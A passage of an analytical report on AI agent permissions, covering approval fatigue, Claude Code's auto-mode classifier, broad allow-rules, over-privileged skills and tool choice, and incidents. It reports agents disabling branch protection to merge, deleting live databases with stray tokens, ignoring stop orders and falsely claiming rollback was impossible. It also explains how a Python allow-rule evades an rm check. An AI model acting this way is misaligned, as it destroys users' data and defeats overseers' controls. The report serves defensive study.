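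Tenable found that the share of organizations with unused or unrotated (not replaced) keys for highly privileged identities fell from 84% in its 2024 report to 65%. This is compatible with the previous result, despite the apparent conflict, because a company can remove or rotate the keys to its most powerful accounts and leave its other keys unchanged.

A key's age doesn't show whether its access is excessive, because a program may use a three-year-old key every day for the one operation it needs. Datadog's 2024 data also cover use: 60% of AWS users had an active key more than a year old, and over half of these users had credentials that had gone unused for more than 90 days. So at least 30% had credentials that were both old and idle. This is consistent with the prediction that unused access grows with age, but testing the prediction would also require the idle share among newer keys, which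 the figures don't include.

Cloud providers have the data to test the prediction properly by comparing older and newer accounts of the same type. They would have to exclude accounts that began with administrator rights, because those accounts can't gain any more permissions.

According to Microsoft's 2024 report, software identities linger because programs fall out of use gradually, without the last day that several company systems record for an employee. Developers may also have written a program's credentials into other code, so deleting them can break something unexpected. Microsoft found that the share of inactive software identities fell from 80% to 40% in a year and credited its own product, though the change in its sample could account for some of the drop.

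Records can show that an account is idle, but not whether its owner forgot it, is afraid to delete it, or is keeping it for a yearly task. The company would have to ask the owner, and many agents don't have an owner.

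## Telemetry and experiments on approval prompts

Cloud records show the result of an access decision, often long after someone made it. Records from coding agents can show the decision itself, because the agents ask a person before many of their actions and the software can log each answer. Under the economic account, friction should lead people to approve requests with less thought or to grant broader access. Data from 2026 show people doing both, though much of it comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code and has developed an automated replacement for its approval prompts.

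### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93% in March.

A high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. If one request in 500 is dangerous, someone who reads every request and never makes a mistake will still approve 99.8%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise since March could mean that users are paying less attention or that the agent is proposing fewer bad commands.

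Anthropic compares the prompts with plans, which Claude Code can present for approval before it starts work. Users approve only 61% of plans, so they clearly read some of what the agent shows them. But users can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to security, such as disliking the design, while a single command gives them less to disagree with. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the 36-point gap in approval rates comes from approval fatigue. To measure that, researchers would need to show users requests they ought to refuse.

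### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it caused no harm, because only the text had changed.

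Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
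| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had also reviewed the commands that auto mode allowed, they would have stopped only six more, so human review would have added almost no protection in this setting.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue among people supervising agents. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through everything quickly, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared.

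Reviewers of agents' code show a similar trend over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents on GitHub. The reviewers approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while they made 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have started writing better code, which would justify both more approvals and fewer comments. The study had no measure of code quality that could rule this out.

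Anthropic's testers had little reason to protect a test environment. The loss L in the earlier calculation was close to zero, so a tester who wanted to finish the session could sensibly approve anything. Developers would probably be more careful with their own projects. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder, and subtler commands might have fooled more of the testers. The study can't show whether developers would catch a larger or smaller share of dangerous commands at work, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of that share.

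Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default for most of its plans. It reported no false-alarm rate for the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. Even so, the gap is hard to dismiss, because developers working on their own projects would have to catch 6.5 times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode. An independent group could settle much of the doubt by repeating the experiment with its own commands and including harmless ones.

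### From prompts to standing rules

A user who is tired of prompts can also stop them from appearing. According to the security company UpGuard (2026), after a user has approved several similar actions, Claude Code offers to add a rule that allows them without asking. The rule has to cover commands that differ slightly, so the tool may propose one that allows a command with anything after it. According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command permanently allows that command in that project.

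As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The increase fits the prediction that access accumulates, though that rate can't last a full year because the share would pass 100%.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users have rules that allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that cover interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of users with a rule. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone with a rule has one that allows almost everything. If they are percentages of users with a rule, about 24% of all users have one that broad.

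UpGuard's data provide a partial check from outside the company. UpGuard analyzed 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub and found that 14.5% allowed any Python command, 14.4% allowed any command for Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs) and 2.6% allowed any command in a new shell. Since one file can contain all three rules, between 14.5% and 31.5% of the files had at least one of them. This range fits the lower reading better, but each file covers only one project, and UpGuard published its analysis in January, before much of the growth that Anthropic reported. Developers don't normally publish these files, so those who do may be unusual.

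A rule that allows any Python command doesn't restrict what the Python program does. Suppose a user allows Python so that an agent can run tests, but still requires approval for `rm`, the command that deletes files. The agent can write and run a short Python program that deletes a folder, and the approval requirement never applies because the agent didn't use `rm`. It could also use Python to read stored passwords, upload files or start any other program on the machine.

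The rule allows almost everything, limited only by the user's account and any sandbox. Other rules have similar loopholes. In UpGuard's sample, 29.0% of files allowed `find`, a search command that can also run other commands. A single approval can have the same problem, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. A prompt to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

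Users rarely turn refusals into rules. Only 1.1% of the files in UpGuard's sample contained any rule that forbade an action, while 22.2% let the agent use `rm` without asking. This fits the earlier argument that people complain about too little access but not about too much.

Even a rule for a single tool can cover much more than the user had in mind. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 50 real agent sessions from six developers at two companies. They identified 291 actions that went beyond what the developer had approved earlier in the session, such as deleting a folder in a different project. They then replayed the sessions with an "Always Allow" rule for each tool. Such rules don't examine where or how the agent uses a tool, so they flagged none of the 291. The share of such actions is more informative, since 291 out of 1,435 suggests that about one action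 in five exceeded the earlier approval, at least as the researchers defined it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) says more generally that always-allow choices reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface".

Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users have either used this bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

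The security company Pluto Security found that 94% of organizations with heavy agent use, meaning at least 1,000 sessions a month, had at least one session with approval prompts off, according to *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026). Pluto's research director told Zorz that this "isn't a share of users", and it isn't a share of sessions either. If each session had only a 0.3% chance of running without prompts, about 95% of organizations with 1,000 sessions would have at least one such session. The 94% is therefore compatible with prompts being off very rarely or most of the time, so Anthropic's 25% is more useful.

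None of these researchers varied the number of prompts to see whether people then wrote broader rules. Heavy users see more prompts and also have more time to collect rules, so prompts and rules could increase together without one causing the other. But users' own explanations suggest that the prompts are a cause. In a user study by Li and colleagues, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

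### Rules written before the work starts

People might write better rules in advance, when no prompt is interrupting them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

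One group approved or denied each action. In another, a model let eight actions through and prompted the participant to approve or deny the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The remaining participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| How participants controlled the assistant | Participants | Average prompts | Overreach that went ahead |
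|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | 34 | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| Answering when a model asked | 44 | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Writing rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 148 of 245 (60%) |

After statistical adjustment, participants with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The gap between the rules group and the group with the model was smaller and wasn't reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

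The rules failed mainly because they left most decisions until the assistant asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. All the private-information requests were overreach, so choosing "never" for that category would have blocked them without interfering with the tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, though they couldn't have known what the assistant would request.

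It is less clear why participants with rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. Part of the difference may arise because strict participants chose "never" and so weren't asked. That can't explain the overall result, which also counts the actions that "never" rules blocked. Writing the rules may have made participants feel they had already been careful, but Yan didn't test this.

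Approving overreach wasn't always a mistake. Most participants in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many users would welcome that kind of initiative. But participants also approved some actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take. Yan matched 56 of the overreach prompts in the rules group to such statements by the same participant, and participants approved 24 of those prompts.

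The study took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

Yan's participants wrote rules before they had seen any prompts from the assistant, and mostly avoided committing themselves. Claude Code users seem to have the opposite problem, since many write their rules after dozens of prompts and allow far more than the task needs. The two groups differ in other ways, but a rule might work better if the tool proposed it after the user had made a few decisions, and limited it to the recipient, folder or amount the user had approved. Yan suggests something similar.

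### Predicting the user's answer

Software could also learn a user's preferences and answer prompts automatically. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people online and asked them to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with various tools. Some requests were for data the task didn't require.

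Participants more often granted too much access than too little. Although every permission question came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect unnecessary data, participants shared data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly believed that a task required it. They were more careful with obviously sensitive data and often withheld Social Security numbers even when the task required them.

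The researchers then built a model that predicted each participant's decisions from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. A program that approved every request would have been right 69% of the time, because participants allowed that share of requests. Without a user's earlier decisions, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than approving everything. Adding decisions from just one to four earlier tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

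The model wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that participants would have refused. These errors matter more than its average accuracy because sharing data is hard to undo. When Wu and colleagues counted only the model's most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only about a quarter of the requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest. The researchers also tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers and left out one-time decisions, which may be harder to predict.

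A more accurate model would still not ensure least privilege, because it predicts what the user would approve rather than what access the agent needs. If users approve too much, even a perfectly accurate model would too. It could also treat approvals that users gave out of fatigue as their preferences, a risk that Salerno and colleagues raised.

### Letting a model review the actions

Auto mode judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it, rather than imitating the user's past answers. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the current project without further review. A classifier, the second model in the experiment, reviews riskier actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside services, before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.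 When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Allowed the action | 17% |
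| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed the attempt | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to overreach but the least precise, because it represents only about nine actions. The true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier and reports fewer misses on artificial attacks.

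Auto mode can't be relied on to keep an agent within the bounds of an earlier approval. When Li and colleagues replayed their 50 sessions through it, it stopped only six of the 291 actions that went beyond the developer's approval. They don't consider this a defect, because auto mode is meant to catch dangerous actions, and deleting a folder in the wrong project can look like ordinary file work. The result is consistent with the 89% from Anthropic's experiment, where every command was clearly dangerous.

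Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates for all sessions are probably much lower.

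The comparison is less convincing because users chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts that Anthropic published, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production systems. If many users do the same, the manual sessions will include more of the work where mistakes cause serious harm. Manual approval would then look worse than auto mode even if the two were equally good at preventing mistakes.

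The same problem affects the main evidence of a benefit. Anthropic says that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Some increase is plausible, because the agent works nine times as long between interruptions, according to Vorwerck. But the people who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro had begun building his own version before auto mode existed, and he often runs three or four sessions at once. He would probably submit more code than a colleague who uses an agent occasionally. If auto mode users would have shipped 15% more without it, the mode itself would add only about 9%. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure how useful the changes were.

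Anthropic could now better estimate how auto mode affects output. It made auto mode the default for new sessions on some plans from August 14 but left it optional for Enterprise customers at first. Comparing how output changed in the two groups would remove much of the bias that comes from users choosing auto mode themselves.

The benefit matters even if it is smaller than 25%, because a security team that insists on manual prompts is asking developers to give up that extra output for a check that, in the experiment, missed most dangerous commands. That gives developers an understandable reason to turn the prompts off.

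### The access that remains

Auto mode screens actions but does not change the underlying account's permissions. In the earlier calculation, the classifier lowers p, the chance of misuse, but the possible loss L still depends on what the account can do. If the classifier misses a command to delete a database, only the account's permissions can prevent the deletion. A thief who copies the agent's token and uses it elsewhere bypasses the classifier.

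In one case in Pluto's data, a project's protection rules blocked a coding agent from merging a change. The agent switched the protection off, merged the change and switched the protection back on. It could do this without an attacker or a stolen password because its account had permission to change the rules. A classifier might have stopped the agent, but removing that permission from its account certainly would have.

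Auto mode ignores broad allow-rules that would let the agent run any code, including those for any Python command, but it doesn't delete them from the user's settings. They apply again when the user switches to another mode. A developer who returns to manual approval to be more careful with a production system may therefore bring back a rule that lets the agent run any Python program without asking.

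The classifier can sometimes stop an agent from gaining more access than it needs. At Anthropic, it did this when an agent that had to set up read-only billing access tried to use a role with full administrative control. It doesn't reduce the access an agent already has, so a company has to do that separately. Gusto, for example, routes its agents' tool requests through a proxy that limits their permissions before auto mode reviews anything.

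## Tests of agent tools and of agents' own choices

Even when a team sets an agent's permissions carefully, the agent's tools and its choice among them can give it more access than it needs. A ready-made tool may do more than a task requires because its maker built it for many customers, and an agent with several suitable tools may pick a more powerful one than necessary.

### Skills that do more than the user asked

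Many agents load skills, which are packages of instructions and code for a particular kind of work. The agent picks a skill by reading its short description, then follows its instructions and runs any scripts it includes. One published skill, "deep-work", tracks periods of focused work and charts them. A user who asks for last week's chart only needs the skill to read local records. But its instructions also tell the agent to send the report, the computer's network settings and its command history to someone on Telegram, a messaging service.

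Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, describe this skill and a program they built to find others like it. They consider an action excessive if the user's request didn't authorize it or if the task would have succeeded without it. The program works in four steps:

1. It maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts and picks out those that don't seem to fit the skill's stated purpose.
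2. For each suspicious action, a language model writes requests that should lead an agent to perform it.
3. An agent carries out each request twice in an isolated environment, once with the action and once without it.
4. A language model judges whether the request authorized the action and whether the second run still achieved the user's goal.

This comes closer to measuring need than subtracting used permissions from granted ones, because it tests whether the agent can do without the action.

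The researchers collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable packages. The program confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of them, or 9.6%. In 84% of those 6,590, at least some of the excess came from the written instructions, so a scan of the code alone would often miss it.

The researchers checked 300 of the 6,590 skills the program flagged and estimated that 94% of the flags were correct. In a test on 200 skills that people had labeled, the program found 95 of the 100 with excessive actions but wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 without any. If it also wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless skills in the full collection, about 4,000 of the 6,590 flags would be false alarms. The two estimates may differ because the harmless skills in the labeled sample were harder to judge than most.

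The 9.6% includes both malicious and careless skills, so it doesn't show how many makers overreached by accident. It also measures what skills do, not the permissions of the accounts they use.

### Why makers ask for so much

An action that one user doesn't need may be essential to another. For example, a skill that examines code might send its report to a company server, which helps a user who wants to share the report but not one who wants a local summary. When Wu and colleagues deleted the excessive actions they had found, agents could finish only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks (58%).

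A maker therefore has a reason to request every permission that any of its customers might use. In the earlier calculation, a team had a 2% chance of needing a certain permission in a year. A maker with 1,000 such customers can expect about 20 of them to need it, so leaving it out almost guarantees complaints. But if an attacker misuses the permission, the customer bears most of the loss. As a result, a tool with ten functions may request ten permissions even if a typical customer uses only two.

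The union of permissions can also grow. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, warns that MCP servers request more permissions as they add features but never drop any when they remove features. It does not measure how common this is.

An earlier paper, *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), searched the code of 2,562 MCP servers and found network functions in 1,438 (56%), functions that control other programs or the system in 1,237 (48%), and file functions in 613 (24%). It concluded that servers often have excessive privileges, but the counts don't show this, because a server that fetches web pages, for example, has to use the network.

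Li and colleagues also concluded that less popular servers behave more aggressively, since servers with ten or fewer stars on GitHub (a rough measure of popularity) accounted for 1,837 risky function calls. But their figures for the different star ranges add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers, so they almost certainly count servers rather than calls. On that reading, the data point the other way:

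| GitHub stars | Servers | Use the network | Control the system | Use files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–1,000 | 668 | 47% | 52% | 31% |
| More than 1,000 | 57 | 74% | 93% | 67% |

The most popular servers are the most likely to use each kind of access. This is only modest evidence that makers add functions to serve more customers, because the top group is small and popular servers are probably larger programs anyway.

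A server also has to identify the caller before it can give different customers different access. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 41% of 7,973 live servers required no authentication. Some may offer only public information, but others exposed sensitive data.

A maker can attach conditions to excessive actions instead of deleting them. Wu and colleagues rewrote the skills so that an agent should perform such an action only when the user's request calls for it. All 249 legitimate tasks then worked, and the number of cases in which a task triggered an excessive action fell from 472 to 54. The rewritten skills also reduced excessive actions by 86% to 90% in four commercial agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Trae). But the agent still has to follow the conditions, and it sometimes missed one in long instructions. The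 rewrite also leaves the account's permissions unchanged.

### Agents that switch to stronger tools

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose more powerful tools than they need. They wrote 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, education and health care. Each gives the agent three narrow tools and three powerful ones, and any of the six can do the job alone. For example, the agent can enroll a student in a course by submitting the adviser's usual form or by forcing the entry as an administrator.

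The first call to each narrow tool fails with a temporary error, such as a brief service outage, but a second call works. The powerful tools always work. The agent has five turns. Its choice counts as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three narrow ones.

The rates for 11 models ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and six were above 30%. The other models were GPT-5.2, GLM-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-v3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Grok 4.1 Fast, MiniMax-M2.7 and Llama-3.1-8B. Models made over-privileged choices more often after failures. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

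Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models in October and also tested three of them without the errors. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices was 57% with errors and 8% without, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's was 63% and 6%, so most of these two models' over-privileged choices were reactions to the errors. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 13% in both conditions, far below the 56% in the original study, so the results can depend heavily on how researchers run a model.

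The original score also leaves out many unnecessary uses of powerful tools. It doesn't count them after the agent has tried each narrow tool once, even though a second try would have worked. Kimi K2.5 scored 18% in the rerun but used a powerful tool at some point in 87% of scenarios.

### Instructions, labels and training

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent to use the least powerful tool that will do. Yang and colleagues found that this instruction helped but became less effective as failures accumulated. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues also tried labeling each tool with its type of access and a privilege score from 1 to 10. These are their results without help and with both the instruction and the labels:

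| Model | Used a powerful tool: no help | With both | Finished without one: no help | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.7% | 67.5% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 63.4% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
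| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried each narrow one. Adding the instruction to retry at the same privilege level more often prevented the switch altogether. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more tasks safely with the instruction alone than with both the labels and the instruction.

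Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used powerful tools, but it rarely finished its tasks. It usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is safe, but a person then has to step in. If the economic account is right, some people would respond by granting broader access.

Training has produced larger improvements in small models. Yang and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 65% to 27%, with little loss of general ability, by training it on examples of careful tool choice and rewarding it for finishing tasks with narrow tools. After ordinary safety training, which taught models to refuse harmful requests, one model's rate fell only from 69% to 63%, and another's rose from 50% to 61%.

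In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a different small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks that involved running commands and calling tools. On new tasks, the share of attempts with excessive access fell from 4.6% to 0.8%, and the share that finished safely rose from 64% to 98%. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, the models from the other two runs finished safely about 86% of the time, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

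### Broad tools that are easier to use

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with invented requests about email, online shopping and files. In one part, with 600 requests, the model chose one of 20 skills. In the other, with 1,543 requests, it received a skill's full instructions and chose from all the tools in that area. Each skill and tool had a privilege level from 0 to 4, which the model couldn't see, and the prompts didn't tell it to prefer lower levels. The model failed a request if it chose a more powerful option than the request required or made no usable choice.

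GPT-5.4 failed most often, 52.7% of the time when choosing skills and 66.6% when choosing tools. The lowest failure rates were 35.5% for skills (Claude Opus 4.7) and 45.2% for tools (Qwen 3.6-Max). The other models tested were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Models chose the wrong skill for 3% to 17% of requests whose wording made the required access fairly clear, but for 75% to 87% of those whose wording seemed to imply a broader scope. They also failed on 75% to 98% of tool choices where a broader tool was easier to call. In one example, a user asks how many emails are unread. The model chose a tool that summarizes the whole mailbox and needs no details over a narrower one that requires the name of a folder and an account.

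The failure rates for tools probably overstate the problem. The benchmark treats any tool outside its reference answer as over-privileged, even one with a low privilege level. In one example, a user wants to send a high-priority email, but the expected tool can't set a priority. A model that chose a more powerful tool to set the priority was marked as failing, although it was doing what the user had asked. For online shopping, no model matched the reference answers more than 2.2% of the time, which suggests that some of them were too strict. The skill test doesn't have this flaw because it compares privilege levels directly.

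In both benchmarks, models often chose more access than they needed, even when no attacker was involved. Inconveniences such as a temporary error or an extra detail to fill in made this more common. The rates differed widely between the benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made over-privileged choices in 2.6% of the scenarios in the original tool study, compared with 40% of the skill choices and 56% of the tool choices in FORTIS. Neither benchmark used real systems, so none of these figures is a good estimate for a deployed agent.

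Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that something outside the model has to enforce limits on it, because models exceeded limits that a skill's instructions stated plainly. Several prototypes enforce limits this way.

### When agents write access rules

The effects of an agent's choice can last much longer when its task is to grant access. In the billing case described earlier, an agent setting up read-only access tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, and Anthropic's approval mode stopped it. Otherwise, whoever received the billing access could have changed or deleted almost anything in the account until someone noticed and removed the role. Anthropic chose this case to show that its approval mode works, and it doesn't say how often agents make such mistakes or why this one did.

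Models can also write access rules that are too broad in ways that are hard to see. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) gives the example of a policy that should let only "the assigned nurse" see a record, which a model may turn into a rule that admits every nurse. When a model wrote rules directly in one attempt, it left out the required condition in 60% of the policies that depended on ownership and 44% of those that depended on status. For policies meant to forbid an action, 62.5% of the rules didn't correctly forbid it. This simple method was the baseline for the paper's own, so a more careful process should do better.

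An access rule that is too broad can still be valid code, so a syntax check won't catch it. Testing whether the right people can get in won't catch it either, because a rule that admits every nurse also admits the one assigned to the patient. A team has to test requests that should fail, such as one from a nurse who isn't assigned to that patient.

Models can also grant too little access. On AuthBench, a benchmark that Tu and Tu summarize, leading models left out some access a task needed and granted some it didn't need. An agent that lacks access it needs and can edit its own role may respond by widening that role, much as the administrators in the earlier study did by trial and error. Yang and colleagues deliberately excluded errors about missing permissions from their 544 scenarios, so the results don't measure how often this would happen.

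### What the tests can explain about organizations

In both benchmarks, the agent had the powerful tools from the start. The results therefore don't explain why a team would grant them, and an agent can't choose a tool its team has withheld. None of these researchers asked toolmakers why they request so much access, so the explanation that they do it to meet their customers' combined needs is still inferred from how the tools behave.

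Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, may choose differently. Both were available by July 2026, but neither benchmark included them. Greater capability doesn't guarantee more restraint. GPT-5.4 failed more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in all eight FORTIS settings, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed less often overall than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Agents' choices could still affect how well an organization removes excess access, because cleanup tools usually keep any permission that an agent has used recently. Suppose an agent runs once a day and, on each run, has a 2% chance of using an administrator tool unnecessarily. Over 90 days, there is about an 84% chance that it will do so at least once. If it does, a cleanup based on those 90 days of logs will leave the administrator permission in place.

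## Incident reports

An agent's choice of tool in the benchmarks put nothing of value at risk, but in 2025 and 2026 several companies lost live data or had it stolen through access that an agent or a connected tool held. The companies involved have made public statements about five of these cases. Three of the five began with an agent's mistake and two with stolen tokens.

### One database for testing and live data

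Replit sells an AI agent that builds and runs apps, often for people who don't write code. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to stop changing the code, including 11 times in capital letters. The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin called the project a demo app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, so the loss was smaller than many headlines implied.

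The agent needed to write to a database while it built the app. Replit used the same database for previews, tests and the live app, so an agent that could change test data could also delete live data. Nobody at SaaStr chose this setup, and the company says it never imagined that the databases would be the same. According to an answer to *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?* on Replit's user forum, the platform didn't directly allow separate databases. Customers who realized they needed a second database could connect one from another provider.

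Replit over-provisioned the agent from the first day. This saved its customers some setup but left them with most of the risk, as happens when toolmakers request every permission that any customer might use.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. The company also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit's documentation now says that the agent can't modify the production database. But if the agent deletes a table from the development database, publishing the app deletes the table from the production database too. The user has a chance to notice the deletion before publishing.

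### A token for domain names that could delete a database

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies to manage reservations and payments. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database on April 24, 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry). The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the company's founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

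The agent deleted PocketOS's data using a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove domain names, but it also allowed the holder to delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which were stored with the data, so PocketOS had to use a copy that was three months old. Rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data.

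PocketOS and Railway agree that the token was far too broad but disagree about why. Crane says Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created the token and offered no way to limit tokens to particular operations. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a token to one workspace or one project, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that "the path of least resistance" led to too much access.

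Abdelwahab also says that the right scope existed, but The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, points out that even Railway's narrowest token could do anything within one environment. A token for changing domain names in production could therefore also delete production volumes. Using the narrowest token would have protected PocketOS's other projects but probably not this database.

Crane says the company would never have stored the token if it had known what it could do. This claim fits the finding that administrators made far fewer insecure fixes once they had better error messages, though people tend to say such things after a loss. Crane doesn't say how old the token was or whether anyone still used it, so it's unclear whether PocketOS had also failed to remove it on time.

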